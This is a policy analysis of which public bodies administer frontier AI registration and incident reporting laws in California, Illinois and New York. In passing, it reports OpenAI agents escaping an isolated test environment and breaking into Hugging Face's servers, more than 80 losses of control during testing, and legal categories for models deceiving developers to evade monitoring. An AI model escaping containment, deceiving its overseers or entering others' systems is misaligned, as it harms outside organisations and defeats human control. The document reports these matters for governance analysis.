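# Choosing a regulator for frontier AI model registration

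## What a frontier model register does and what its administrator needs

A frontier model register is a public body's record of general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, or of the companies that build them. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Governments want registers because a few private companies hold most of the knowledge about these models.

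When the law requires a company to tell the government that it is about to train a frontier model, the body it must tell depends on the jurisdiction. It is a financial regulator in New York, an emergency agency in California and the European Commission in the European Union. Rival bills in the US Congress name several other bodies. The administrator is the body that receives the filings, keeps the register and writes the filing rules. It may or may not also punish companies that break those rules.

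### Registration, disclosure and licensing

Registration is a duty to tell a public body about oneself or one's model, without needing its approval. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, for example, a person who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days. The department does not decide whether that person is fit for the work, but wilfully failing to register can lead to five years in prison. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, liken registration to ticking a box, so that government can monitor an activity and respond when something goes wrong.

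Disclosure rules require people or organisations to give specified information to a public body or to the public. For example, California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn customers directly about carcinogens. Licensing rules prohibit an activity until a public body approves it. For example, a company cannot run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed its application and granted a licence.

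Official names don't reliably show which of these a law contains. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing their costs and benefits, so the procedure is effectively a licence. New York's "disclosure statement" and the EU's duty to notify the Commission both function as registration under other names.

Registration has one large practical advantage over licensing because a government can start it before anyone agrees on what a safe model looks like. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the Guha research, warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria or standards for testing models before release, which would take months if not years to set up. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, treated registration and reporting as one of three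 building blocks. The others were a process for setting safety standards and a means of enforcing them, either a supervisory authority with power to punish or a licensing regime.

### Registering models or registering developers

Every register needs a rule about who has to file. The usual rule is a training-compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training above which the law applies. US laws set it at 10^26 and the EU at 10^25. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 10,000 of them working together without loss would need 116 days. Only a company with a very large budget can use that much compute. The developer can also estimate the figure before training starts, and no official has to judge whether the model is dangerous.

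But compute is only a proxy for capability. Anderljung and colleagues, who were early advocates of using it, offered it as an initial way to find the models that matter and conceded that their own definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the proxy is already becoming less reliable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better the more computation it used to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

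Counting the operations is also hard. The total depends on whether it includes the computation one model uses to write training text for another, and whether the repeated part of a training run counts twice if the run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that different states will answer these questions differently, and that a company near the threshold will prefer whichever answer keeps it below.

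One proposal would regulate the developer instead of the model. Its sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than training methods do, and a legislator with no technical background can understand it. More fundamentally, some risks do not belong to any particular model. A company might let a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems, and a rule about models would cover neither failure. A rule about developers also removes the need to decide when an updated model has become a new one.

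One objection to this is that a company could spread its spending over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that the trick would be obvious with only five to ten firms at the American frontier. The other objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to it.

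US laws contain a mixed rule, which places heavier duties only on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains frontier models and also exceeds a revenue threshold. The choice of rule affects the choice of administrator. An accountant can check a company's revenue or research budget, but checking a claim that a training run stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations takes an engineer with access to the company's records.

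### What the register holds, and why its advocates want it

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, drew up a detailed design. Before releasing a model, its developer would file:

- the company's identity and basic details, and whether the model is open-source
- the model's size, its training compute, an outline of its architecture and general information about the hardware
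- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the security measures that protect the model
- the results of any tests the developer has run, and how they worked
- what the model does, and how the company monitors it after release

The developer would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Most of this is, by design, information that a company already has. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet a safety standard, because McKernon and colleagues considered the methods for testing models in 2024 too immature to support either.

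They expect a register to have four benefits. Officials could track what frontier models can do, identify the models and companies a law applies to, target new rules at models with particular features, and learn about the subject by running the register. Because of this last benefit, they want a government agency to run it with as little outsourcing as possible. Otherwise, contractors would gain the knowledge that the government needs. They also cite two cases in which governments relied on private parties and regretted it. Reliance on credit-rating agencies contributed to the mortgage crisis of 2008, and the US aviation regulator let Boeing certify aspects of its own aircraft, an arrangement that investigators later blamed for failures and crashes. They think the agency should be national, since a city or state would struggle to enforce the duties. That counts against the current American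 arrangements, in which states moved first.

The design includes fines set as a share of annual turnover, but it relies more on buyers for enforcement. Businesses that buy access to a frontier model would have to check that it is registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work. The government would keep the register's contents confidential, but anyone could look up whether a given model was on it.

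Hadfield, a legal scholar, co-authored that design, so her later article, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), develops the same position more fully and is not independent support for it. The article starts from James Scott's idea of legibility, that a state can tax or govern only what it can see, which is why early states mapped land and imposed surnames. Frontier models are unusually hard to see. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but trade secrecy hides how a company trained its model, no established science predicts how the model will behave, and public laboratories cannot afford to build their own frontier models.

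Hadfield therefore argues that a threshold should sit where the government's knowledge ends, whether or not danger begins there. This partly answers the complaint about compute, since a bad measure of danger may still be a fair guide to what officials have not yet examined. But a small model built by a new method is exactly what officials would want to learn about, and o1-mini would have stayed off the register.

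The duty on buyers would also create what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If every commercial customer must check a model's registration, suspending that registration would quickly halt the model's use. This power brings registration close to licensing. The developer still needs no permission to begin, but an official can take away the right to sell. An administrator with that power would need a procedure for hearings and appeals, and evidence strong enough to withstand them.

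Both versions tie the filing duty to a model's release rather than its training. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only inside its own business, say to trade on financial markets, might never have to file. The company in the opening example, which is only about to train, would not yet have to file anything with the government under either proposal.

### Whether agencies can use what they collect

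Guha and colleagues accept that a register has uses. It gives each model an official identity, so an agency can tell whether two incident reports concern the same system, and they cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. But they question whether an agency could verify everything developers file. Only an in-depth audit can confirm some of the claims, and an agency may have neither the staff nor the legal authority to carry one out.

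Their best evidence comes from medicine. Sponsors of clinical trials must enter their results in a federal database, and in one sample almost 55% of trials violated the reporting rules. Late reporting can bring fines of thousands of dollars a day, yet officials at the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health had avoided punishing anyone. Both agencies have enough scientists, but their officials seem to have been unwilling to use the penalty, so an expert administrator can still end up with a bad register.

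The federal government did little better at listing its own uses of AI. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish inventories of them, but at best half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial-recognition system. Part of the trouble was disagreement over what counted as AI, a problem that a numerical threshold would mostly avoid.

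Some of the other doubts apply less to a frontier register than to registration in general. Guha and colleagues fear that filings could swamp an agency, and note that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted more than 120,000 models; a threshold of 10^26 would cover only a handful of companies. They also argue against a single new AI regulator, because at least eight federal agencies already have powers that touch AI and a new one would know little about medicine, employment or banking. An office that only keeps a list of general-purpose models does not need to know much about those fields. Their argument that registration is most useful when a government decision depends on it is harder to dismiss. A legislature that cannot name such a decision has probably not thought about which body should hold the information.

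### The administrator's tasks and six criteria

Before any company files, the administrator has to set the threshold, or at least keep it current and explain how to count towards it. Unless the statute settles every detail, this requires rulemaking power, the statutory authority to issue binding, detailed rules. The administrator then receives the filings. If the register also takes reports of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or loss of control over it, someone has to be on duty to read them.

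Next, the administrator has to protect the information it holds. McKernon and colleagues observe that test results could help someone misuse a model, and that a data centre's location could help a saboteur. The administrator also has to check that filings are accurate by comparing them with one another, asking questions and inspecting where the law allows. It publishes whatever the public may see, even if that is only a list of names. When a company files late, falsely or not at all, the administrator punishes it or refers the case to a body that can.

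Six criteria for judging a candidate follow from these tasks.

| Criterion | What the administrator needs | Tasks that depend on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Authority to write binding rules, demand documents and punish, or a partner that will | Setting the threshold, checking, punishing |
| Technical skill | Staff who can read a filing and notice what is missing | Setting the threshold, checking |
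| Independence | Distance from the companies that file, and from politicians who may want one of them spared or pursued | Checking, publishing, punishing |
| Safe handling of secrets | Secure systems, vetted staff and legal protection against forced release | Receiving, protecting, publishing |
| Funding | Money that outlasts a single budget | All of them |
| Speed | The ability to change a rule or act on an incident before the facts have moved on | Setting the threshold, receiving incident reports |

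No existing body is likely to do well on all six, partly because some of them conflict. The plainest conflict is between skill and independence. Most people who can read training records work, or used to work, at the companies that produce them. An administrator can hire these people, borrow them or rely on the companies for help, but each option brings it closer to the firms it is meant to check. Boeing's self-certification shows how that can go wrong. But Guha and colleagues point out that an agency with no view into the companies' systems may not know what to ask for.

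A confidential register costs more to keep accurate. In the securities markets, analysts and shareholders' lawyers check what companies publish, which saves the government much of that work. The administrator of a confidential register must do all the checking with its own staff. Fees paid by developers would free the administrator from yearly budget arguments with the legislature, but with so few payers, each would have leverage over it. Binding requirements also take longer to issue than guidance. In the United States, a binding rule normally goes through public notice and comment and may then face a lawsuit. An agency can issue guidance in weeks, but companies can ignore it.

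A legislature can ease some of these conflicts by giving the filings to an office that guards secrets well and the penalties to a body that is used to going to court. That body then depends on the office to recognise false or missing filings and refer them, so the office needs technical skill, though it may have been chosen for its ability to keep secrets.

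## California and Illinois: an emergency agency receives, the Attorney General enforces

In California, frontier developers send confidential filings to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties. Illinois has copied this division of work and added a yearly outside audit. California's first frontier AI bill had proposed a specialist body instead.

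### How California dropped its specialist body

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. The first version would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the division and certify to it each year, under penalty of perjury, that they had followed the bill's safety rules. The division would have done most of an administrator's job by reviewing the certificates, issuing guidance and advising the Attorney General on possible violations, and it would have charged developers fees to cover its costs.

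Wiener cut the division in August 2024. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had requested this in a letter the month before, as part of a wider request that the state hold companies liable for harm instead of policing their precautions in advance. Wiener's amendments partly met that wider request. They barred the Attorney General from seeking civil penalties until harm had occurred or was imminent, which left a standing supervisor with less to do.

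The final bill had a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency, the parent of the Department of Technology. The board would have approved the agency's regulations on which models the bill covered and how auditors should work. The amendments removed the office that would have read developers' compliance statements and incident reports, and developers would have sent these to the Attorney General, not to the board.

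Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. A California Assembly analysis called the new bill narrower than its predecessor, with a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. In July 2025 the draft still required audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but the version Newsom signed that September does not require audits or create a board.

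OES seems to have been added to the bill late. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) notes that the official estimate of the bill's costs left out the office's share because of late amendments. Legislators therefore chose an emergency agency without an official estimate of what the work would cost it.

### What developers publish and what they file

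The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Document | Who produces it | Where it goes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | The company's website | Yearly review; changes go online within 30 days |
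| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The company's website | At or before release |
| Summary of risk assessments for models in internal use | Large frontier developers | OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | OES, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |
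| Warning of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Any suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it secures unreleased models and how it uses outside evaluators. The company chooses the content, and according to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. But once a large developer has published its framework, failing to follow it is a violation. The Attorney General can therefore enforce safety commitments that the company wrote itself, though a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

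The quarterly summaries cover models in internal use, which the McKernon and Hadfield register designs left out. In California, a large developer that assesses the catastrophic risk of such use must send OES a summary. An earlier draft of the bill would have made these assessments public, but it was amended to require confidential summaries instead, according to a California Legislature analysis.

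These requirements do not amount to registration, because a developer does not have to tell the state that it exists or that it has passed the compute threshold. A company with revenue under $500 million that never has a reportable incident need not contact OES, so the office cannot compile a full list of frontier developers from the filings it receives. New York, by contrast, gave a financial regulator the job of keeping a list of large developers.

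### Which incidents count

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, by one of several listed routes such as help with a biological weapon
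- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Of the four categories, only deception can count before anyone has suffered harm. The theft of a frontier model would not trigger a report under any of them if the thief had not yet used the copy. This is odd for a law whose stated purpose includes warning the government of emerging risks. The restriction came late, in amendments that narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

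In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that the company had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Under the law's definition, an attack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can be reportable only under the deception category, and lawyers could argue about whether it qualifies. Newsom's office evidently thought the law was too narrow. In September, Newsom asked two agencies, including OES, how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as these attacks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI had itself called in August for amendments that would require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its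 AI safety laws*.

### What an emergency agency brings, and what it lacks

OES has advantages as a recipient of reports. It runs a round-the-clock warning centre, coordinates with local and federal agencies, and carries out the state's homeland security strategy. It also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose staff already handle sensitive reports about attacks. The AI reporting portal is on that centre's page. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers use the portal to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and members of the public can also use it to report incidents.

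SB 53 makes little use of the office's speed, however. Its fifteen-day reporting deadline is far too long for an emergency response, and New York allows only 72 hours. Urgent reports go to whichever authority suits the incident, which may be a police force rather than OES.

The law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. OES must restrict access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. Either OES or the Attorney General may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. From January 2027, OES must also send the legislature and governor a yearly report with aggregated, anonymous information about the incidents it has reviewed.

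The office has almost no power to find out more. SB 53 gives it no right to inspect a company, demand its records or test a model. Its only rulemaking power is to declare a federal reporting rule equivalent to California's, so that a developer can follow the federal rule instead. The office cannot change the compute threshold or explain how to count towards it. The statute counts fine-tuning and other later training, but doesn't mention generated training text or restarted runs, the two problems Ball and Ramakrishnan raised.

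The Department of Technology is responsible for keeping the definitions current, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first report is due by January 2027. The governor's budget requested one permanent manager for this work and $360,000 in one-time funding for temporary staff or consultants, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026). The request also lists technical and risk assessments of frontier models among the department's duties, which is a lot of work for so few people.

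The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 suggests that the administration expected more of the SB 53 work to fall to the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, than to OES. For SB 53, it allotted eight positions and $2.2 million to the department, and two positions and $618,000 to OES, which would have 1,914 positions in total. The same California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee agenda lists a request larger than the OES one, three positions and $668,000, for helping cities and counties plan the evacuation of pets. Committee staff recommended in March 2026 that legislators leave both SB 53 requests open, so the final budget may differ.

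If five to ten companies each file four summaries a year, two people may well be enough to read all 20 to 40. Judging them is harder because, to notice that a company's assessment omitted an important test, a reader has to know which tests exist and what a model of that kind can do. The SB 53 request doesn't mention hiring people who have evaluated frontier models.

The office's largest technology project is a reason for concern, but a weak one, because running a telephone network is a different skill. In 2018–19 OES expected to finish a digital replacement for the state's 9-1-1 system by 2022. It paused the project in late 2024, amid reports that dispatch centres had lost or misrouted calls, and now expects to finish in 2030. Committee staff wrote that the office's earlier updates had left out or understated significant problems.

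### Separating the inbox from the courtroom

It is reasonable to give the filings to a body that can't punish companies, because they may be more candid with it. In American aviation, pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power over their licences, and the aviation regulator limits the penalties for those who report. California also separates receiving reports from enforcement, but a developer gets no immunity for reporting an incident, and OES is free to pass the report on.

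The separation also creates a referral problem, because SB 53 does not require OES to tell the Attorney General about a late, false or missing filing. The law's sharing provision covers incident reports and reports from employees, but not the quarterly summaries. Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing summary, yet it is unclear how that office would learn of one unless OES volunteered the information. The Attorney General could also hear from whistleblowers, since the law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the office about a violation or a serious danger to the public.

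SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. A fine of that size is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer that counts as large. The penalties section covers only large frontier developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that fail to do so.

Unlike OES, the Attorney General's office can demand evidence. In September 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and around the end of the month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. His office is also building its own AI expertise, according to Mediafax's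 *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which cites an interview he gave to Reuters.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems. OpenAI had itself reported to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these cases were attacks on outsiders. The company replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the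 Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

These older laws give Bonta some remedies that SB 53 does not. He is asking for a court order changing how OpenAI operates and for the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That is far below SB 53's maximum, but the court order could matter much more to the company. Others can sue too, and a nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the same attack in September (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

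The case also suggests that the Attorney General may depend little on OES, the agency that receives the filings. Bonta's office learned of the 80 losses of control by questioning the company. Because filings with OES are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported any of these incidents to the agency. But questioning also has limits. Bonta's office told reporters that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem was unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

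### Illinois sends reports to both offices and requires an audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The law uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Like California, Illinois chose an emergency agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It administers the law in consultation with the state's Attorney General, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers send the agency the same kind of quarterly summary as in California.

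In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the emergency agency and the Attorney General at the same time, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The agency therefore doesn't need to refer incidents to the Attorney General, but companies may be less candid than they would be with an office that cannot sue them. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $3 million per violation, and large developers must file disclosure statements, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Lawmakers moved the law's start from 2027 to 2028.

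The bigger change is that every year a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have shown competence in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The signed report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest, the company's internal controls and any material departures from the law.

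This somewhat reduces the skill that the state needs. Agency staff no longer have to check whether a company carried out the tests it promised, but they do have to judge whether the auditor was competent and whether its methods could have found a failure. The law gives them limited help. It does not define "internal controls", as DLA Piper (2026) observes, so two auditors could examine different things and both claim to have completed the audit.

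The state does not automatically see the whole report either. The developer keeps the full version and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The agency and the Attorney General also receive a redacted copy, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An official who wants to know what was redacted therefore starts with little more information than the public has, which makes poor use of an agency chosen partly for its ability to keep secrets.

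It is also unclear whether enough qualified auditors exist. Didech, a sponsor of the bill, argued that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. Much of the audit involves checking whether a company followed its written procedures, which accounting firms know how to do, but few of them have experience testing whether a model can help build a weapon. The developer also pays its auditor, much as banks once paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and can hire a different one the next year. This gives the auditor a reason to please the developer, even with the ban on result-based fees.

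### California moves towards outside verification

California has since begun to build a similar market. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess the safety and risk of AI systems. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity. Newsom then ordered state agencies to speed up implementation of both laws, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

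That account leaves out which body will run either law. Early drafts had the Attorney General designate the private verifiers under SB 813 and the Government Operations Agency enrol auditors under AB 1405, but legislators may have reassigned either job before the bills passed. If the Attorney General kept the role in SB 813, the same office would approve the verifiers and sue the companies they had cleared, so it might have to argue in court that a verifier it had approved was wrong.

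A register of auditors is easier to run than a register of models, because an official can check qualifications and financial ties without understanding how a model works. But McKernon and colleagues' objection to outsourcing applies here too.

On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would give the state far more to do. They propose that California itself set baseline safety standards, require independent testing at every stage from training to release, widen incident reporting, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Hadfield, whose register design includes an "off-switch", was one of the expert advisers. OES is a plausible candidate to give a shutdown order because an emergency agency is used to acting quickly on incomplete information. But a mistaken order could cut off every business that relies on the model, and whoever gives it would have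 only hours to decide whether the company's account of the danger was right.

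## New York: a financial regulator keeps the register

From 1 January 2027, New York will keep a public list of large frontier developers. California's law does not require such a list. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will bar these companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and paid their share of the cost of supervision. They will file the statements with a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies. Legislators originally chose an emergency agency, as California did.

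### From an emergency agency to a financial regulator

The New York legislature passed the first version of the Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Both could have read a developer's unredacted safety plan, and the division would have received a summary of a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An analysis on JD Supra put the maximum penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

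Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025 but made her approval conditional on amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She objected in her signing memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that she and legislative leaders agreed to define the covered companies by revenue, lower the penalties and create an oversight office in DFS. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

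The amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the 2025 text. The new text adopts SB 53's definitions, drops the audit and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also narrows the incidents that companies must report. The first version listed the theft or escape of model weights and critical failures of technical controls, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Under the final text, companies must report a stolen model only if the theft causes death or injury.

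The move to DFS therefore came out of Hochul's negotiations, though it is unclear who first suggested it. Her stated reasons mostly explain the rewrite as a whole rather than the choice of DFS. In *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the New York Governor's Office's December announcement, she said building on California's law would create "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment because it reduced the patchwork of state rules. But if matching California had been the only aim, New York would have kept its emergency agency.

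Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of DFS, came closest to giving a reason for choosing her department when she said in the same announcement that DFS had led in writing rules for how financial companies adopt AI. The duties in the final Act suggest a more practical reason. The new office has to write rules, charge companies for its costs and hold hearings before it fines them, all of which a financial regulator does routinely and an emergency agency rarely does.

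### What goes on the register

The rules for the register are in section 1428 of the General Business Law, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A large frontier developer's disclosure statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
- its principal owners
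- three contact people, the first of whom must answer questions from the office and other government bodies

The ownership rule depends on whether the company's shares trade publicly. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and most have no such owner. But federal securities law already requires investors with more than 5% of a publicly traded company's voting shares to identify themselves. The rule is most useful for private developers, whose owners the public may not know. Their filings would name, for instance, a foreign state fund that had sold a large stake within the previous five years.

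The statement contains almost nothing about the company's models. The statute does not require their number, names, training compute or test results. McKernon and colleagues designed a register with six kinds of information, and New York collects only the first, the company's identity and basic details. The office will know whom to contact after an incident, but the register will not help it tell whether two incidents involve the same model.

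A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". But the statement need not identify any model, so an official comparing the old and new versions might not be able to tell which model had been transferred. The office can correct this without new legislation, because it prescribes the form and can require other information on it.

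Section 1428 creates a registration requirement, though it resembles a licensing rule because a company may not operate without a current statement. The Act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete statement from a company that has paid, and no power to suspend one, so the office lacks the "off-switch" that Hadfield wants. Hochul has since said that the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

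The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, leaving out their contacts' details. The list makes enforcement easier because a journalist or a rival can notice a missing name. The public may also be able to request the disclosure statements themselves. The Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal-use risk from the state's public-records law, but not disclosure statements. Other exceptions in the public-records law might still protect parts of them.

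Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less do not have to register, but they must still report incidents and publish a basic transparency report when they release a model. The office could learn of such a company only from its website, a news report or its first accident.

### Making developers pay for their supervisor

The large developers together pay the office's operating costs, including indirect costs. DFS already charges banks and insurers for their supervision, so it has experience calculating and collecting such bills.

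Because so few companies will pay, each one's share depends heavily on how the office divides the cost. The Act requires "pro rata" shares but does not specify whether they depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. According to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, the state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act. If ten companies split that equally, each would owe about $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. If shares were based on revenue, two or three companies would pay most of the cost.

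Those firms would find the charge hard to avoid. The Act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, so a company could escape the charge only by no longer serving customers there, and the remaining firms would then have to cover the same costs. The more likely danger is that developers will press for a small office, arguing each year that it doesn't need more engineers, and the people best placed to judge that claim work for the developers.

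### Incident reports and risk summaries

The office learns what models do through two other kinds of filing. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company determines that the incident happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe it did. The report gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company can amend the report later, so it has little excuse for waiting until its investigation is complete.

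As in California, developers must also warn a suitable authority within 24 hours of an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This warning does not replace the report to the office (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas cualquier*, 2026). Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review those from the public.

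Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of internal-use risk every three months, as in California, but in New York any other schedule needs the office's agreement. DFS guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so a summary covering January to March 2027 would be due by the end of April.

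New York has partly solved California's referral problem. The Act clearly allows the office to share incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies, and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. Officials must therefore decide whether a weak or late summary is worth referring, though they are not required to refer it. From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report with anonymized incident information and any recommended changes to the law.

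The office has much broader power to make rules than California gave its emergency agency. It may adopt any rules needed to implement the Act, and it may consider requiring more reporting or publication where that would help safety and transparency. The Act gives three examples: information about what happened after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and the filing of safety frameworks with the office. A rule could require developers to list their models, or specify how to count the generated training text and restarted runs that Ball and Ramakrishnan worried about. The office could not change the threshold of 10^26 operations by rule, because the statute sets it.

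### Two enforcers

The office and the Attorney General can each punish a large developer, but for different failures.

| Failure | Who acts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing disclosure statement, or false information left uncorrected | The DFS office, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| Unpaid share of costs | The DFS office, after notice and a hearing | An amount equal to the share owed |
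| Missing or inadequate framework, transparency report or risk summary | The Attorney General, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Failure to report an incident | The Attorney General, in court | The same |
| Materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | The Attorney General, in court | The same |
| Failure to follow the company's own framework | The Attorney General, in court | The same |

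A company that never filed a disclosure statement would owe the office $365,000 after a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for any developer that the rule covers. No company of that size would change its plans to avoid such a fine. The Attorney General may be able to add to the fine, because her powers cover any document that the Act requires a company to transmit, and a disclosure statement seems to be one. Under section 1428, the section's fines come on top of other penalties under the Act.

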